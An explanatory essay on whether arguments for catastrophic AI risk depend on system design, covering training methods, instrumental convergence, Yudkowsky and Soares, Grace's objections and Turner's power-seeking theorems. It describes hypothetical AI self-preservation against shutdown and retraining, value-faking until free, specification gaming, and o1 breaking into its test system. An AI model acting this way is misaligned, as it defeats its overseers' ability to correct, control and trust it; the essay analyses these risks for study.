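# Does the Case for AI Risk Depend on How the AI Is Built?

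## What counts as an architecture, and the routes to general AI

The main arguments that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe are older than the AI systems people now use. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) set out two of their central claims about artificial agents in general, meaning machines with some final goal and some degree of skill at reaching it. He wrote before the arrival of large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that first learn to predict text and then go through further training. Most of today's leading general-purpose systems have an LLM at their core. Some researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, to come from another design, perhaps one closer to the human brain. Does an argument for AI risk made with one kind of machine in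 mind apply to another?

In a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a superintelligence, a system far better than they are at intellectual work, to cure cancer as fast as possible. It gives every living person tumours, because that is the quickest way to run the trials. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gave the same aim to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, and asked whether it would consider doing this. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Russell's story may be about a kind of machine that nobody is building, or a chat may be weak evidence of how a far more capable system would act with tools, time and a goal to pursue. The answer depends partly on the system's architecture, which in this debate roughly means how it works.

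### Four things with one name

Engineers mostly use "architecture" to mean the pattern in which the parts of a neural network connect. Most leading models are transformers, which, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, use an "attention" mechanism to focus on the most relevant parts of the input. A recurrent network instead reads a sequence piece by piece and keeps a running summary. A diffusion model starts from noise and cleans up the whole output over many passes. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses this narrow sense when it lists architecture as one setting among several, alongside batch size and the choice of optimiser. Verma (2026) also uses it in *What Broke & Why*, a self-published guide to training language models, whose chapters on architecture cover the types of layer inside one open model, Qwen3.5.

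A system's learning method, the procedure by which experience changes it, is separate from its architecture. Imitation learning trains a system to output what a human would in the same situation. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains it to choose actions that raise a numerical reward. Evolutionary search makes many variants of a system, keeps those that score best and varies them again.

The objective is what training scores. The same network and learning method will produce a chess program that is good at winning or one that is good at losing, depending on which result training rewards.

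Deployment is how people set up and run the network, including whether it plans over many steps, keeps a memory, continues to learn, and runs as one copy or a million. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that present LLMs are not very agentic by themselves but can become so inside a larger program. A user supplies an objective, the LLM writes a plan, software carries it out, and the LLM revises the plan based on the results. Developers call this software scaffolding. The chatbot and the agent can have identical weights, which are the numbers in the network that training adjusts.

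Arguments about risk usually depend on learning method, objective and deployment, and rarely on network structure. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, made a similar distinction when a reader commented on his *Response to Blake Richards* that a system's architecture matters much more for danger than its loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Byrnes answered that he did not care at all about architecture if it meant 96 transformer layers rather than 112. He thought it mattered a great deal if it meant a world-model that learns by prediction, joined to a particular kind of reinforcement learner, though each of those parts has its own loss function. He added that reinforcement learning (RL) is a problem statement, not an algorithm, so knowing the reward is not enough to predict what an RL system will do.

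The best-known full statement of the risk argument, Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), fits this pattern. It concerns systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy; they make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives; and they plan using fairly accurate models of what gaining power would lead to. None of these properties is defined in terms of a neural network. Architecture can still matter indirectly, for instance by determining whether a model reasons in text that people can read or only in internal numbers.

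### The routes

LLMs come first here because they exist. In pre-training, developers take an enormous body of text and adjust the weights, θ, to maximise a quantity that *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes as

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right]$$

Here x is a passage of T tokens (words or pieces of words), and each term contains the probability that the network gave to the actual next token, given only the tokens before it. Supervised fine-tuning then applies nearly the same formula to curated prompts and answers, but counts only the tokens of the answer. Both stages are imitation learning, because the target is existing text, much of it written by people.

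In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes its own attempts, and training favours the ones that score well. In RL from human feedback, the score typically comes from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. In RL on verifiable rewards, a program computes the score, for example by running the model's code against tests. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes one popular algorithm, GRPO, which compares each attempt's score with the average for its group. Suppose a model tries a maths problem sixteen times and four attempts pass. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average is 0.25, so each pass counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25, and training makes the model a little more likely to repeat what it did in the passing attempts. If all sixteen fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

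A marker of this kind checks only the answer, not how the model reached it. From this stage on, an LLM's behaviour comes from more than imitating text, and researchers disagree about how big a change that is. Verma, who trained fairly small models on one or a few graphics cards, concludes that RL sharpens a model's existing abilities without expanding them. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) credits large-scale RL with developing reflection, self-checking and a long chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its answer) in R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both could be true if the base model was already capable of some fragments of such reasoning.

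In model-based RL, the system learns a model of the world and uses it to plan. It corrects the model using prediction errors, while another part of the system learns from reward which situations are worth reaching. To choose an action, the system runs candidates through the model and takes the one with the best predicted result. DeepMind's MuZero, which mastered chess and Go without being given the rules, works in roughly this way. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL, has proposed a more ambitious design, which NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* summarises. In this design, every component keeps learning for as long as the system runs, and the system sets itself subtasks, learns to solve them and plans with what it has learned.

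Planners built on learned world-models look similar but don't need reward in training. Yann LeCun is their best-known advocate. A network learns how the world tends to change from video or other sensor data. Designers write a cost function, and when the system runs, a planner searches for actions with a low predicted cost. The system then gets its aims largely from code its designers wrote and its competence largely from the world-model.

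Brain-like AGI is hypothetical. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, Byrnes uses the term for an AGI that learns and thinks on principles similar to the human brain's, not a copy of a particular person's brain. He classes it as a kind of model-based RL, with large systems that learn from scratch and a smaller fixed part that supplies the reward, as pain and hunger do in people. Programmers would have to write the fixed part themselves.

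Whole brain emulation would copy a particular brain by scanning its structure in enough detail for a computer to simulate it. The emulation would need no training, and its behaviour, including its motives, would come from the person scanned.

A neurosymbolic hybrid joins neural networks to explicit rules or programs. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* proposes a design in which the LLM's weights stay fixed and training produces an explicit program, plus the weights of small components that the program calls. A person can therefore inspect the code that determines part of the system's behaviour. Every step has to meet a specification that software can check, whereas ordinary RL on verifiable rewards tests only whether the whole attempt succeeded.

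Evolutionary search scores a population of candidate systems and keeps whatever behaviour scores well. It doesn't need examples to imitate or a world-model. Evolution produced human brains, but running a similar process on computers would probably cost far more than anyone could pay, so researchers mostly use the method for smaller problems, such as improving programs that an LLM has drafted.

General capability might also be spread across many systems. In a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler described broad capability without a central self-improving agent. He argued that agents that rewrite themselves would lose their usefulness even as they became easier to build, though the new capabilities would bring their own risks. Byrnes, by contrast, would count a system that recruits other AIs, or copies itself into a team, as one AGI. In a group, each member may have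 its own training signal, with no signal for what the members do together.

A system can freely combine these routes. An LLM trained with a lot of RL that keeps a memory, plans in a loop and runs in thousands of copies fits several of these descriptions at once.

### The risk argument in numbered steps

Public versions of the argument seldom mention any of this. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps how people reason about AI risk in public debate, found twelve speakers using some form of one chain: AI becomes vastly more capable, its goals do not match human welfare, it develops subgoals such as self-preservation, and most possible goals leave no place for people. Carlsmith's version is more careful and has six premises, each conditional on the ones before. Condensed to five steps, the argument runs:

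1. **Capability.** People will build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power.
2. **Goals.** Some of these systems will plan and act in pursuit of objectives, with a good enough model of the world to see what power would do for them.
3. **Misalignment.** Some of them will pursue objectives that their developers did not intend.
4. **Instrumental convergence.** For most such objectives it helps to stay in operation and gain resources and influence, and the systems will seek these on a scale that threatens people.
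5. **Loss of control.** Some will succeed, and humanity will permanently lose the power to correct them.

Carlsmith argues separately that there will be strong incentives to build such systems, and that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. He put the chance of the whole sequence by 2070 at about 5 per cent, then raised it to more than 10 per cent in May 2022.

Häggström (2021) argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the capability premise requires only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to ends. A system could have a lot of this skill without any wisdom about which ends are worth having.

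The orthogonality thesis supports the misalignment premise. In Bostrom's version, a system's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be, so a highly intelligent machine wouldn't necessarily be kind. But the thesis is only about what is possible, and doesn't give the probability that a particular way of training will produce a particular goal. That depends on the learning method and the objective, so people can accept orthogonality and still disagree about LLMs.

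Definitions of misalignment vary. Thorstad reports that some philosophers use the word for goals that are undesirable from a human point of view, while Carlsmith uses it for unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. The core idea is that the system pursues something other than what its developers intended. Two routes to misalignment come up often. Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. For example, an agent that lost points for every dry tomato it could see put a bucket over its head. Goal misgeneralisation means learning a goal that fits the training situations but differs from the intended one elsewhere. For example, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. Neither agent was dangerous. Thorstad points out that a system which cares slightly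 too much about people drinking green tea would also count as misaligned, so the case for AI risk requires drastic misalignment.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same means are useful for many different goals. Tarsney gives the stock examples of a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead, and a machine that wants more paperclips and so will tend to resist anyone who would make it want fewer. Thorstad separates three claims that are often combined here: that power would help with most goals, that agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. He notes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he does not rob banks, because he also cares about other people and the law. Step 4 depends on something close to the third and strongest claim.

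Loss of control has a weaker and a stronger meaning. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it as humans no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, and it judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that systems then lacked the capabilities for this. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) note that a misaligned system may stay under control if the safeguards are good enough, so step 5 does not automatically follow from step 3. They graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and rated loss of control "weakly plausible".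 That grade describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. Their review covers systems from mid-2025 or earlier, so it is a baseline and does not describe the models of late 2026.

### Hazards that depend on the design and hazards that do not

A hazard is architecture-independent if it follows from what a system can do and where people use it, regardless of how the system works inside. It is architecture-dependent if it requires a particular network structure, learning method, objective or form of deployment. One can test for this by imagining a different design with the same capabilities and asking whether the hazard remains. Someone who orders a capable, obedient system to help make a weapon creates the same hazard whether the system is a transformer or a neurosymbolic program. But only an emulation can inherit cruelty from the person whose brain was copied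 to make it.

Most cases are harder to classify, because a hazard can be independent of architecture in one sense of the word and dependent on it in another. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on the type of network, but it does require that the system plans. It therefore applies to a transformer inside a planning loop but not to the same transformer when it only completes text.

Different designs also affect different steps of the argument. A system that never plans falls outside step 2, however capable it is. Training on human text instead of reward affects step 3 because it changes which goals are likely. Learning after release affects steps 3 and 5 because the system people are running is no longer quite the one they tested.

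A hazard that several designs share may need a different remedy in each. Two systems might both resist being switched off, one because it was rewarded only for finishing tasks, the other because it learned to imitate text by people who wanted to stay alive. Developers would examine the reward in the first case and the training text in the second.

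## The view that the danger does not depend on the design

People who think the danger depends little on design make one of two arguments. Some argue that any capable machine with a goal will end up seeking the same few things, including survival and resources. Others set aside the machine's goals and consider what very capable machines would let people do, or what people would no longer be needed for.

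### From a goal to a reason for surviving

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the boldest version of the argument from goals in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He described tendencies that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design", and he called them drives because they would be present unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. In the accompanying talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he told a conference of AI researchers that the same pressures would act on their systems whether they used neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

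He defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. Such a system is consequentialist, meaning that it picks actions because it predicts they will bring about outcomes it favours. This definition narrows the claim a good deal, because it leaves out systems that never plan.

Omohundro's favourite example is a chess robot. He argues in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that if your goal is to play good chess, and you play no chess once you are off, you should try to stay on. Suppose the robot counts only future wins. It expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running and none if its owner switches it off, and it knows a trick that would block the switch one time in ten. Trying the trick gives it 100 expected wins and giving in gives it none, so it has a reason to resist even though nobody gave it a fear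 of death. The calculation comes out differently if the robot cares only about the game in progress, can't foresee what the switch does, or also gives a lot of weight to doing what its owner says.

The same argument applies to acquiring resources. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, and a robot whose only goal is to win at chess has no reason to care whom it hurts to get them. It also has a reason to copy itself. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later version of the argument, adds that such a system would try to spread its copies out, since losing any one of them would then matter less.

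Omohundro thought that self-improvement would make different designs alike. A system that can rewrite its own software has a strong reason to do so, because it would benefit from a better algorithm for the rest of its existence. But a careless change could alter its goals, so it first has to study itself and work out exactly what those goals are. It would also have a reason to remove its inconsistencies. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive between them forever, using up fuel without ending up better off by their own standards. Omohundro expected the process to end in a system that puts a value on every outcome and maximises the expected value, whatever design its builders started with. He thought forbidding self-modification wouldn't help much, since a clever enough system could build another machine to do the forbidden work.

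This is a much stronger claim than the one about the off switch, and Bostrom does not make it. He points out that an agent can have inconsistent beliefs and lose little as a result if it never expects to meet anyone who would exploit them. He also avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and most people have good reason to file a tax return without feeling an urge to do so.

Bostrom argues that an agent with a final goal about the future has a reason to preserve itself, because it can often make success more likely if it is still around then. Preserving the goal matters more to this argument than preserving the machine. A program that can copy itself might accept deletion as long as another copy with the same goal carries on, but it would still have a reason to stop anyone from changing the goal. Operators might therefore be able to switch off one copy without resistance, yet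 meet a great deal of it if they tried to retrain that copy.

Bostrom argues that even very modest goals may not limit how many resources an agent acquires. An agent that only wants to make 32 paperclips could use more resources to check that there really are 32, then check again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent keeps checking if it has nothing more valuable to do and loses nothing by using the resources. He acknowledges that an agent that can't easily turn raw materials into something useful may often find that more of them aren't worth having, and that rivals complicate the argument in ways nobody yet fully understands. His case for unlimited acquisition therefore applies far better to a superintelligence with no serious competitors than to an AI office assistant.

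Both derivations assume that a system has a goal about the future and chooses actions for their predicted results, whatever it is made of and however it learned. Even a brain emulation would have these instrumental reasons alongside its inherited motives, which Bostrom warns the copying could corrupt. Neither derivation shows how much these reasons would weigh against everything else a system might care about. Benson-Tilsen and Soares called the early arguments "primarily philosophical" in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, and they and others have since tried to turn those arguments into theorems.

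### Machines that nobody designed in detail

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that the builders of a superintelligence would not know its goal, whereas a chess robot's owner at least knows that its goal is chess. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) claims that a superintelligence would kill everyone on Earth if anybody built it using "anything remotely like current techniques" and on the basis of "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". Kraus (2025) quotes this thesis in his review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

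On the book's website, in *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, the two authors write that they meant to warn people about superintelligence and not about LLMs in particular, even though "current techniques" sounds like a reference to LLMs. They discuss LLMs because that approach works at present. They aren't sure it is the shortest path, and they expect researchers to keep coming up with new architectures.

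The technique that matters to them is gradient descent, the method by which developers train nearly all neural networks. With θ again for the weights and J for the training score, each step changes the weights by the rule

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla J(\theta)$$

The gradient ∇J lists how quickly the score would rise with a small increase in each weight, and η sets the size of the step. (The method is called gradient descent because raising a score is equivalent to lowering an error.) A computer repeats this step an enormous number of times. The score is the only measure of behavior in the rule, and two settings of the weights that behave identically in training get the same score, even if one would behave terribly elsewhere.

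*Why does gradient descent matter?*, another page of the website, traces the book's whole picture of disaster to gradient descent. When people demand a new ability from an AI, a simple optimiser finds a way to produce it by trial and error, rather than an engineer choosing one. AI experts understand the training code, which is ordinary readable software, but they know far less about the billions of numbers it produces. Kraus reports that the authors compare them to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will shape its behaviour.

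From there the argument has three steps, which *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?* matches to chapters of the book. The first is that more intelligent systems take more initiative and pursue ends of their own. The second is that those ends will differ at least slightly from what anyone asked for, as people's taste for ice cream differs from what natural selection favoured in their ancestors. The third is that small differences are enough to make a superintelligence prefer a world without people.

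Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first step to hold for any system that has learned to succeed at hard things. The step about unintended ends depends on the two conditions, that a search process found the system's inner workings and that nobody understands them well enough to correct the result. The details of network structure hardly matter. In *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, Yudkowsky admits that he can't remember the details of SwiGLU, a component of many LLMs, because they turned out to be irrelevant to anything larger. Its inventors could not explain why it worked and attributed its success to "divine benevolence". Yudkowsky and Soares regard even the separation between training a model and running it as temporary, and think a treaty would have to allow for dropping the distinction.

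The conditions therefore cover much more than LLMs. MuZero and LeCun's planners also learn by gradient descent. Evolutionary search and brain-like AGI follow other learning rules, but engineers would not choose most of the details of those systems either. A brain emulation fits less neatly, because its makers would copy a mind they did not understand rather than search for one. The clear exception would be a system whose builders understood it well enough to choose its goals. Yudkowsky and Soares do not rule out such a system forever. On their website, they answer "Probably" to the question of whether intelligence is understandable in principle.

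Kraus is not persuaded that ignorance of a system's goals makes terrible goals likely. Evolution had no engineer who could pause it, devise tests and make changes, whereas AI companies have teams of engineers, and must also comply with laws and make useful products. The authors reply that we can learn little about an AI that could kill everyone by testing one too weak to do so. Kraus asks why they expect such a sharp difference between the two, and thinks safety work might carry over from one generation to the next if progress is gradual.

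In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) of the research group AI Impacts disputes the claim about small differences, and her argument depends on how the machine learns. She considers Yudkowsky's older argument that human values are fragile, so that if boredom were left out, for example, the ideal future might be one perfect moment on repeat. She answers that you could equally call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet networks that learn faces from examples almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might forget it, just as a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom. A system that learned values from a great many examples might get many details slightly wrong without missing anything essential. Grace allows one large exception, which is a system that understands its situation and fakes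 the right values until it is free to act on its real ones, which could be almost anything.

Her answer works well for machines whose goals programmers write by hand, but less well for systems that learn largely from reward, because their training examples may contain more information about what scores well than about what people value.

### What kind of goal-directedness?

Grace's main objection applies to Omohundro and Bostrom as much as to Yudkowsky and Soares, because all of their arguments depend on machines having goals. She argues that "goal-directed" has several meanings, and that the arguments for expecting goal-directed machines may use one meaning while the arguments for fearing them use another.

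The frightening kind of goal-directed behaviour is utility maximisation, which means always doing whatever scores best on one fixed ranking of outcomes, given one's beliefs. For many such rankings, a maximiser has a reason to control anything that could affect the result, which could be everything. No physical system can maximise perfectly, because the calculation is too large. Grace uses the term "pseudo-agents" for machines that push towards a goal without being maximisers, and places them on a rough scale. A thermostat is near the bottom, and one that also opens and closes the windows is further up. Much higher is a system that upgrades your house, pays for research and builds a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

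She thinks there is plenty of room for useful machines near the bottom of the scale. Imagine a household robot that consists of a huge number of reflexes: if the body is in the hallway, move north; if it is in the kitchen with its hands down, raise them to the waist. Such a robot might reliably tidy a house. It wouldn't look for strange new ways to get houses tidy, and it would feel no pressure to become a better maximiser, because none of its reflexes leads to thoughts of self-improvement. (Some researchers think that coherence arguments supply such a pressure in general, which is a matter for the formal results.)

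Markets may not favour the most goal-directed systems either. Customers want to hand over an objective and have it achieved, so they will pay for some goal-directedness. But if maximisers tend to damage whatever their owners forgot to mention, they will cause small harms long before they can cause large ones, and customers will notice. Employers often prefer people who follow the rules to people who help the company succeed in ways nobody foresaw. Grace expects markets to produce more agency than is good for society, because some of the damage falls on third parties, but sees no reason to expect a very high degree of it. An AI might behave like a person trying to make Walmart profitable, who makes strategic plans and forecasts but never considers taking over the world to do it.

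A cruder objection is that machines don't want anything at all. Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, does not doubt that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but questions whether we should reason about AI as if it had preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of wanting answers most of this objection. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, a system "wants" an outcome if it reliably steers towards it, anticipating obstacles and adapting when things change, whether or not it feels anything. The online essay *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* gives the example of a blender. Nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

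Grace could accept that definition and keep her objection, because steering comes in degrees. The better reply is that hard tasks push systems towards more steering. Soares makes this case in a comment that a reader quotes beneath the same essay. A table of reflexes might be enough for the hallway and the kitchen, but the world is too large and chaotic for anyone to write out a full plan for something like a programme of biological experiments. Whatever carries out the programme has to keep reasoning as results come in.

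Yudkowsky and Soares add some evidence in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*. During a test of hacking skills, a bug left o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, without the server it was supposed to break into. The model found a way into the system that ran the test, started the missing server and made it print the answer. OpenAI had trained o1 to solve difficult problems in general, not to hack. This does look like a search for a new route, which Grace's reflex robot would never make. But o1 was still pursuing the answer to its assigned exercise, and nothing about the incident suggests that it had any further goal.

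The reply also has to show that the useful tasks are hard enough to require a dangerous amount of steering. MIRI's paper *Misalignment and Catastrophe* claims this for the tasks it considers. The critical review *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* finds the paper's model coherent but disagrees about which tasks people would need AI to do, and concedes that both sides have little more than intuition to go on. Other critics of Soares's position think that a system could achieve long-run goals even if the parts doing the thinking do not want to achieve any. Even if that is true of an LLM, the LLM and its scaffolding together could still steer towards an outcome as persistently as any maximiser, and one would then have to look for the goal in the whole program.

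In August 2022, Grace could imagine an economy where most demand was for systems like GPT and DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. That picture was out of date by 2025, when Kraus described businesses trying to build more autonomous agents because they might be useful and profitable. Grace's distinction still holds, though. Companies want machines that can pursue an objective for longer with less help, but this trend doesn't show how strongly goal-directed those machines have to be. On present evidence, the argument from goals applies to any design that pursues goals strongly enough, and nobody knows where that threshold is.

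### Danger without goals in the machine

The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks most of this debate is about the wrong question. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) assumes a superintelligence that can also act in the physical world, and says it doesn't matter whether it is an LLM or something else. In his view, the fundamental danger is the power the machine confers, whoever ends up using it. He thinks a machine could escape control, but that people fixate on this possibility, and that those who find it implausible then wrongly dismiss the whole risk.

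Nielsen's example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligence to design a virus and help release it. Aum Shinrikyo, a real doomsday cult in Japan with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, ran chemical and biological weapons programmes and tried several times to use the weapons. Its attacks killed dozens and harmed thousands, but fell far short of what its leaders wanted. A superintelligence could give a similar group the competence that Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

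Much then depends on what Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis, that there may be some cheap and easily made technology capable of ending civilisation. This hypothesis is about physics and biology, not AI. Nielsen extends his argument even to enhancing human brains to keep up with machines. He argues that enhanced humans would find the same dangerous technologies, so it makes no difference whether the intelligence is biological or artificial.

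Developers could build machines that refuse such requests, but Nielsen argues that somebody else will build one that doesn't. Understanding reality as deeply as possible is a single clear target, while safe behaviour depends on shifting agreement about which truths are too dangerous, and armies and open-source developers will draw the line in different places from companies. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training made a publicly available model much more helpful for producing dangerous pathogens. The design does make some difference here, since the safeguards were cheap to remove because anyone can copy the weights of an open model and train it further. A system that ran only on rare hardware, or that few people knew how to alter, would spread more slowly, but the underlying capability would be just as dangerous in the hands of whoever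 had it.

Nielsen takes seriously the reply that society would adapt, for example by controlling laboratory equipment and using AI for defence. He expects this to work well in the short run but doubts that institutions can keep up after that. He admits that the whole field is still reasoning from toy models.

In *Are large language models worth it?*, Carlini (2025) makes a similar claim about more familiar harms. Nicholas Carlini, who works at the LLM developer Anthropic, told an audience of LLM researchers that his talk would be "mostly unchanged" if the field switched to something other than LLMs. This claim is worth checking separately for each harm.

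He fears that companies will automate 90 per cent of the work in many professions and dismiss 90 per cent of the staff. That danger depends on what a system can do and what it costs, not on how it is built. The risk of concentrated power does not depend on the design either. For a time in 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok answered questions about Israel and Palestine by looking up Musk's own opinion, which its developers said they had not intended. Any system that millions of people consult would give its owner similar influence. Accidents, such as a coding assistant deleting a company's live database, can happen with any imperfect system that people connect to something important, though a design that let software check each step might have fewer of them.

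It is less clear whether the danger from AI's demand for electricity depends on the design. Carlini notes that power is probably less than a tenth of the cost of a data centre, so the operators can outbid households. He argues that if LLMs became more efficient and more capable, companies would pay even more for the power to run them, so a design that uses as little power as the brain might not solve the problem.

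Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, looks like the exception. The worst case he describes followed an update meant to make GPT-4o more personable, which OpenAI withdrew within days. He also describes a lawsuit in which parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son to kill himself. Training a system to please people encourages flattery in a way that training a theorem prover does not. The owner of another kind of system might still decide that flattery sells, but that harm would come from a business decision, not from how the system learned.

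*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from harms like these to a permanent loss of human control, without a superintelligence or a rebellion. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom have some influence because they can strike, vote or refuse. If AI does nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, these institutions will no longer depend on people, and people will lose much of their influence. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is true of some governments with oil wealth now. These effects can also reinforce one another, for example when firms that no longer need workers use their money to shape the laws.

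This argument requires that AI can replace people cheaply in most of the roles that give them leverage. It skips the steps about goals, misalignment and instrumental convergence, and it applies even if every machine does exactly what its owner asks. Some people would surely ask their obedient machines to protect human interests, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that a company or country that held back from replacing people for this reason would lose ground to competitors that did not. Whether that happens depends on how strong the competition is and on whether governments can agree to limit it, and a different kind of AI would do little to change either.

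## What the formal arguments for power-seeking assume

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to stay in operation and gather resources. Other researchers have since tried to prove this, which requires them to state what they assume about the machine. Those assumptions help show how general the claim is. An early theorem by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, for instance, concerns an agent that divides resources among separate regions of its world, under fixed rules for how resources used now yield more later. Tarsney points out that a result with so many assumptions can give only limited support to a claim about nearly all goals and situations.

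### One way to be off, many ways to be on

Most of the later theorems use a Markov decision process, a simple mathematical model of an agent acting in a world. The world is in one of a fixed set of states, and in each state the agent picks an action. The next state may be partly random, but its probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, and an optimal policy earns the most discounted reward on average.

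*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; conference version 2021) examines which actions would be optimal for most possible reward functions, rather than assuming a particular one.

Suppose an agent has two buttons. One shuts it down for good. The other takes it to a junction, from which it can go to any of three end states and stay there forever. The agent is patient enough that only its final resting place matters, so the stop at the junction counts for nothing. Now draw a reward for each of the four resting places, independently and from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four has the same chance of getting the highest number. Shutdown gets it one time in four, so the best policy avoids shutdown with probability 3/4. With k end states instead of three,

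$$P(\text{avoid shutdown})=\frac{k}{k+1}$$

which is 50% for k = 1, 75% for k = 3 and 99% for k = 99. There is just one way to be off and there are many ways to be on.

The theorem itself does not need independent draws. Any assignment of rewards, say 10 for shutdown and 5, 2 and 0 for the end states, can be shuffled among the states in different ways. Turner and colleagues proved that, for a patient agent, at least as many of the possible shuffles favour ending up somewhere other than shutdown as favour shutdown. That is what they mean by "most" reward functions, so the general theorem guarantees only a half. The 75% comes from the extra assumption about how the rewards are drawn.

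They also defined power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The power of a state s is

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here V* is the total discounted reward an optimal agent would collect starting from s, and the expectation averages over possible reward functions R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot choose where it starts, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

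Optimal agents do not necessarily seek power. In one small environment from the paper's appendix, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with a power of 2/3. North-east is still the better move for two thirds of reward functions, because for those the more powerful state is a detour.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof doesn't depend on a neural network or a learning method, but it does assume that the agent chooses optimally, which no real system does. To show how much this matters, Turner and colleagues note that there is a policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, yet it would be odd to conclude that you have the power to win the lottery. The proof also assumes a finite world that the agent observes completely, and rewards that depend on the state of the world rather than on how the agent behaved along the way. Finally, it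 assumes a symmetry in the environment, meaning that whatever the agent could do after one choice has a matching copy among the things it could do after the other. Shutdown meets this condition easily because a switched-off agent can do only one thing.

The most important assumption in practice is the symmetry over rewards. The argument counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, but developers don't pick rewards by shuffling them. The paper acknowledges that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and replies only that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking.

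The model also leaves out people. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. It acknowledges that there is not yet a formal understanding of when seeking power, in its sense, takes power away from anyone else.

### Retargetability in place of optimality

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption of optimal choice. They consider any procedure that takes a setting θ and produces an outcome. The setting could be a reward function, a list of prices or the position of a dial. Let A be a set of outcomes such as shutdown, and B a larger set such as the ways of staying on. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is one way of rearranging settings, φ, that always turns a preference for A into a preference for B:

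$$p(A\mid\theta)>p(B\mid\theta)\;\Rightarrow\;p(B\mid\varphi\cdot\theta)>p(A\mid\varphi\cdot\theta)$$

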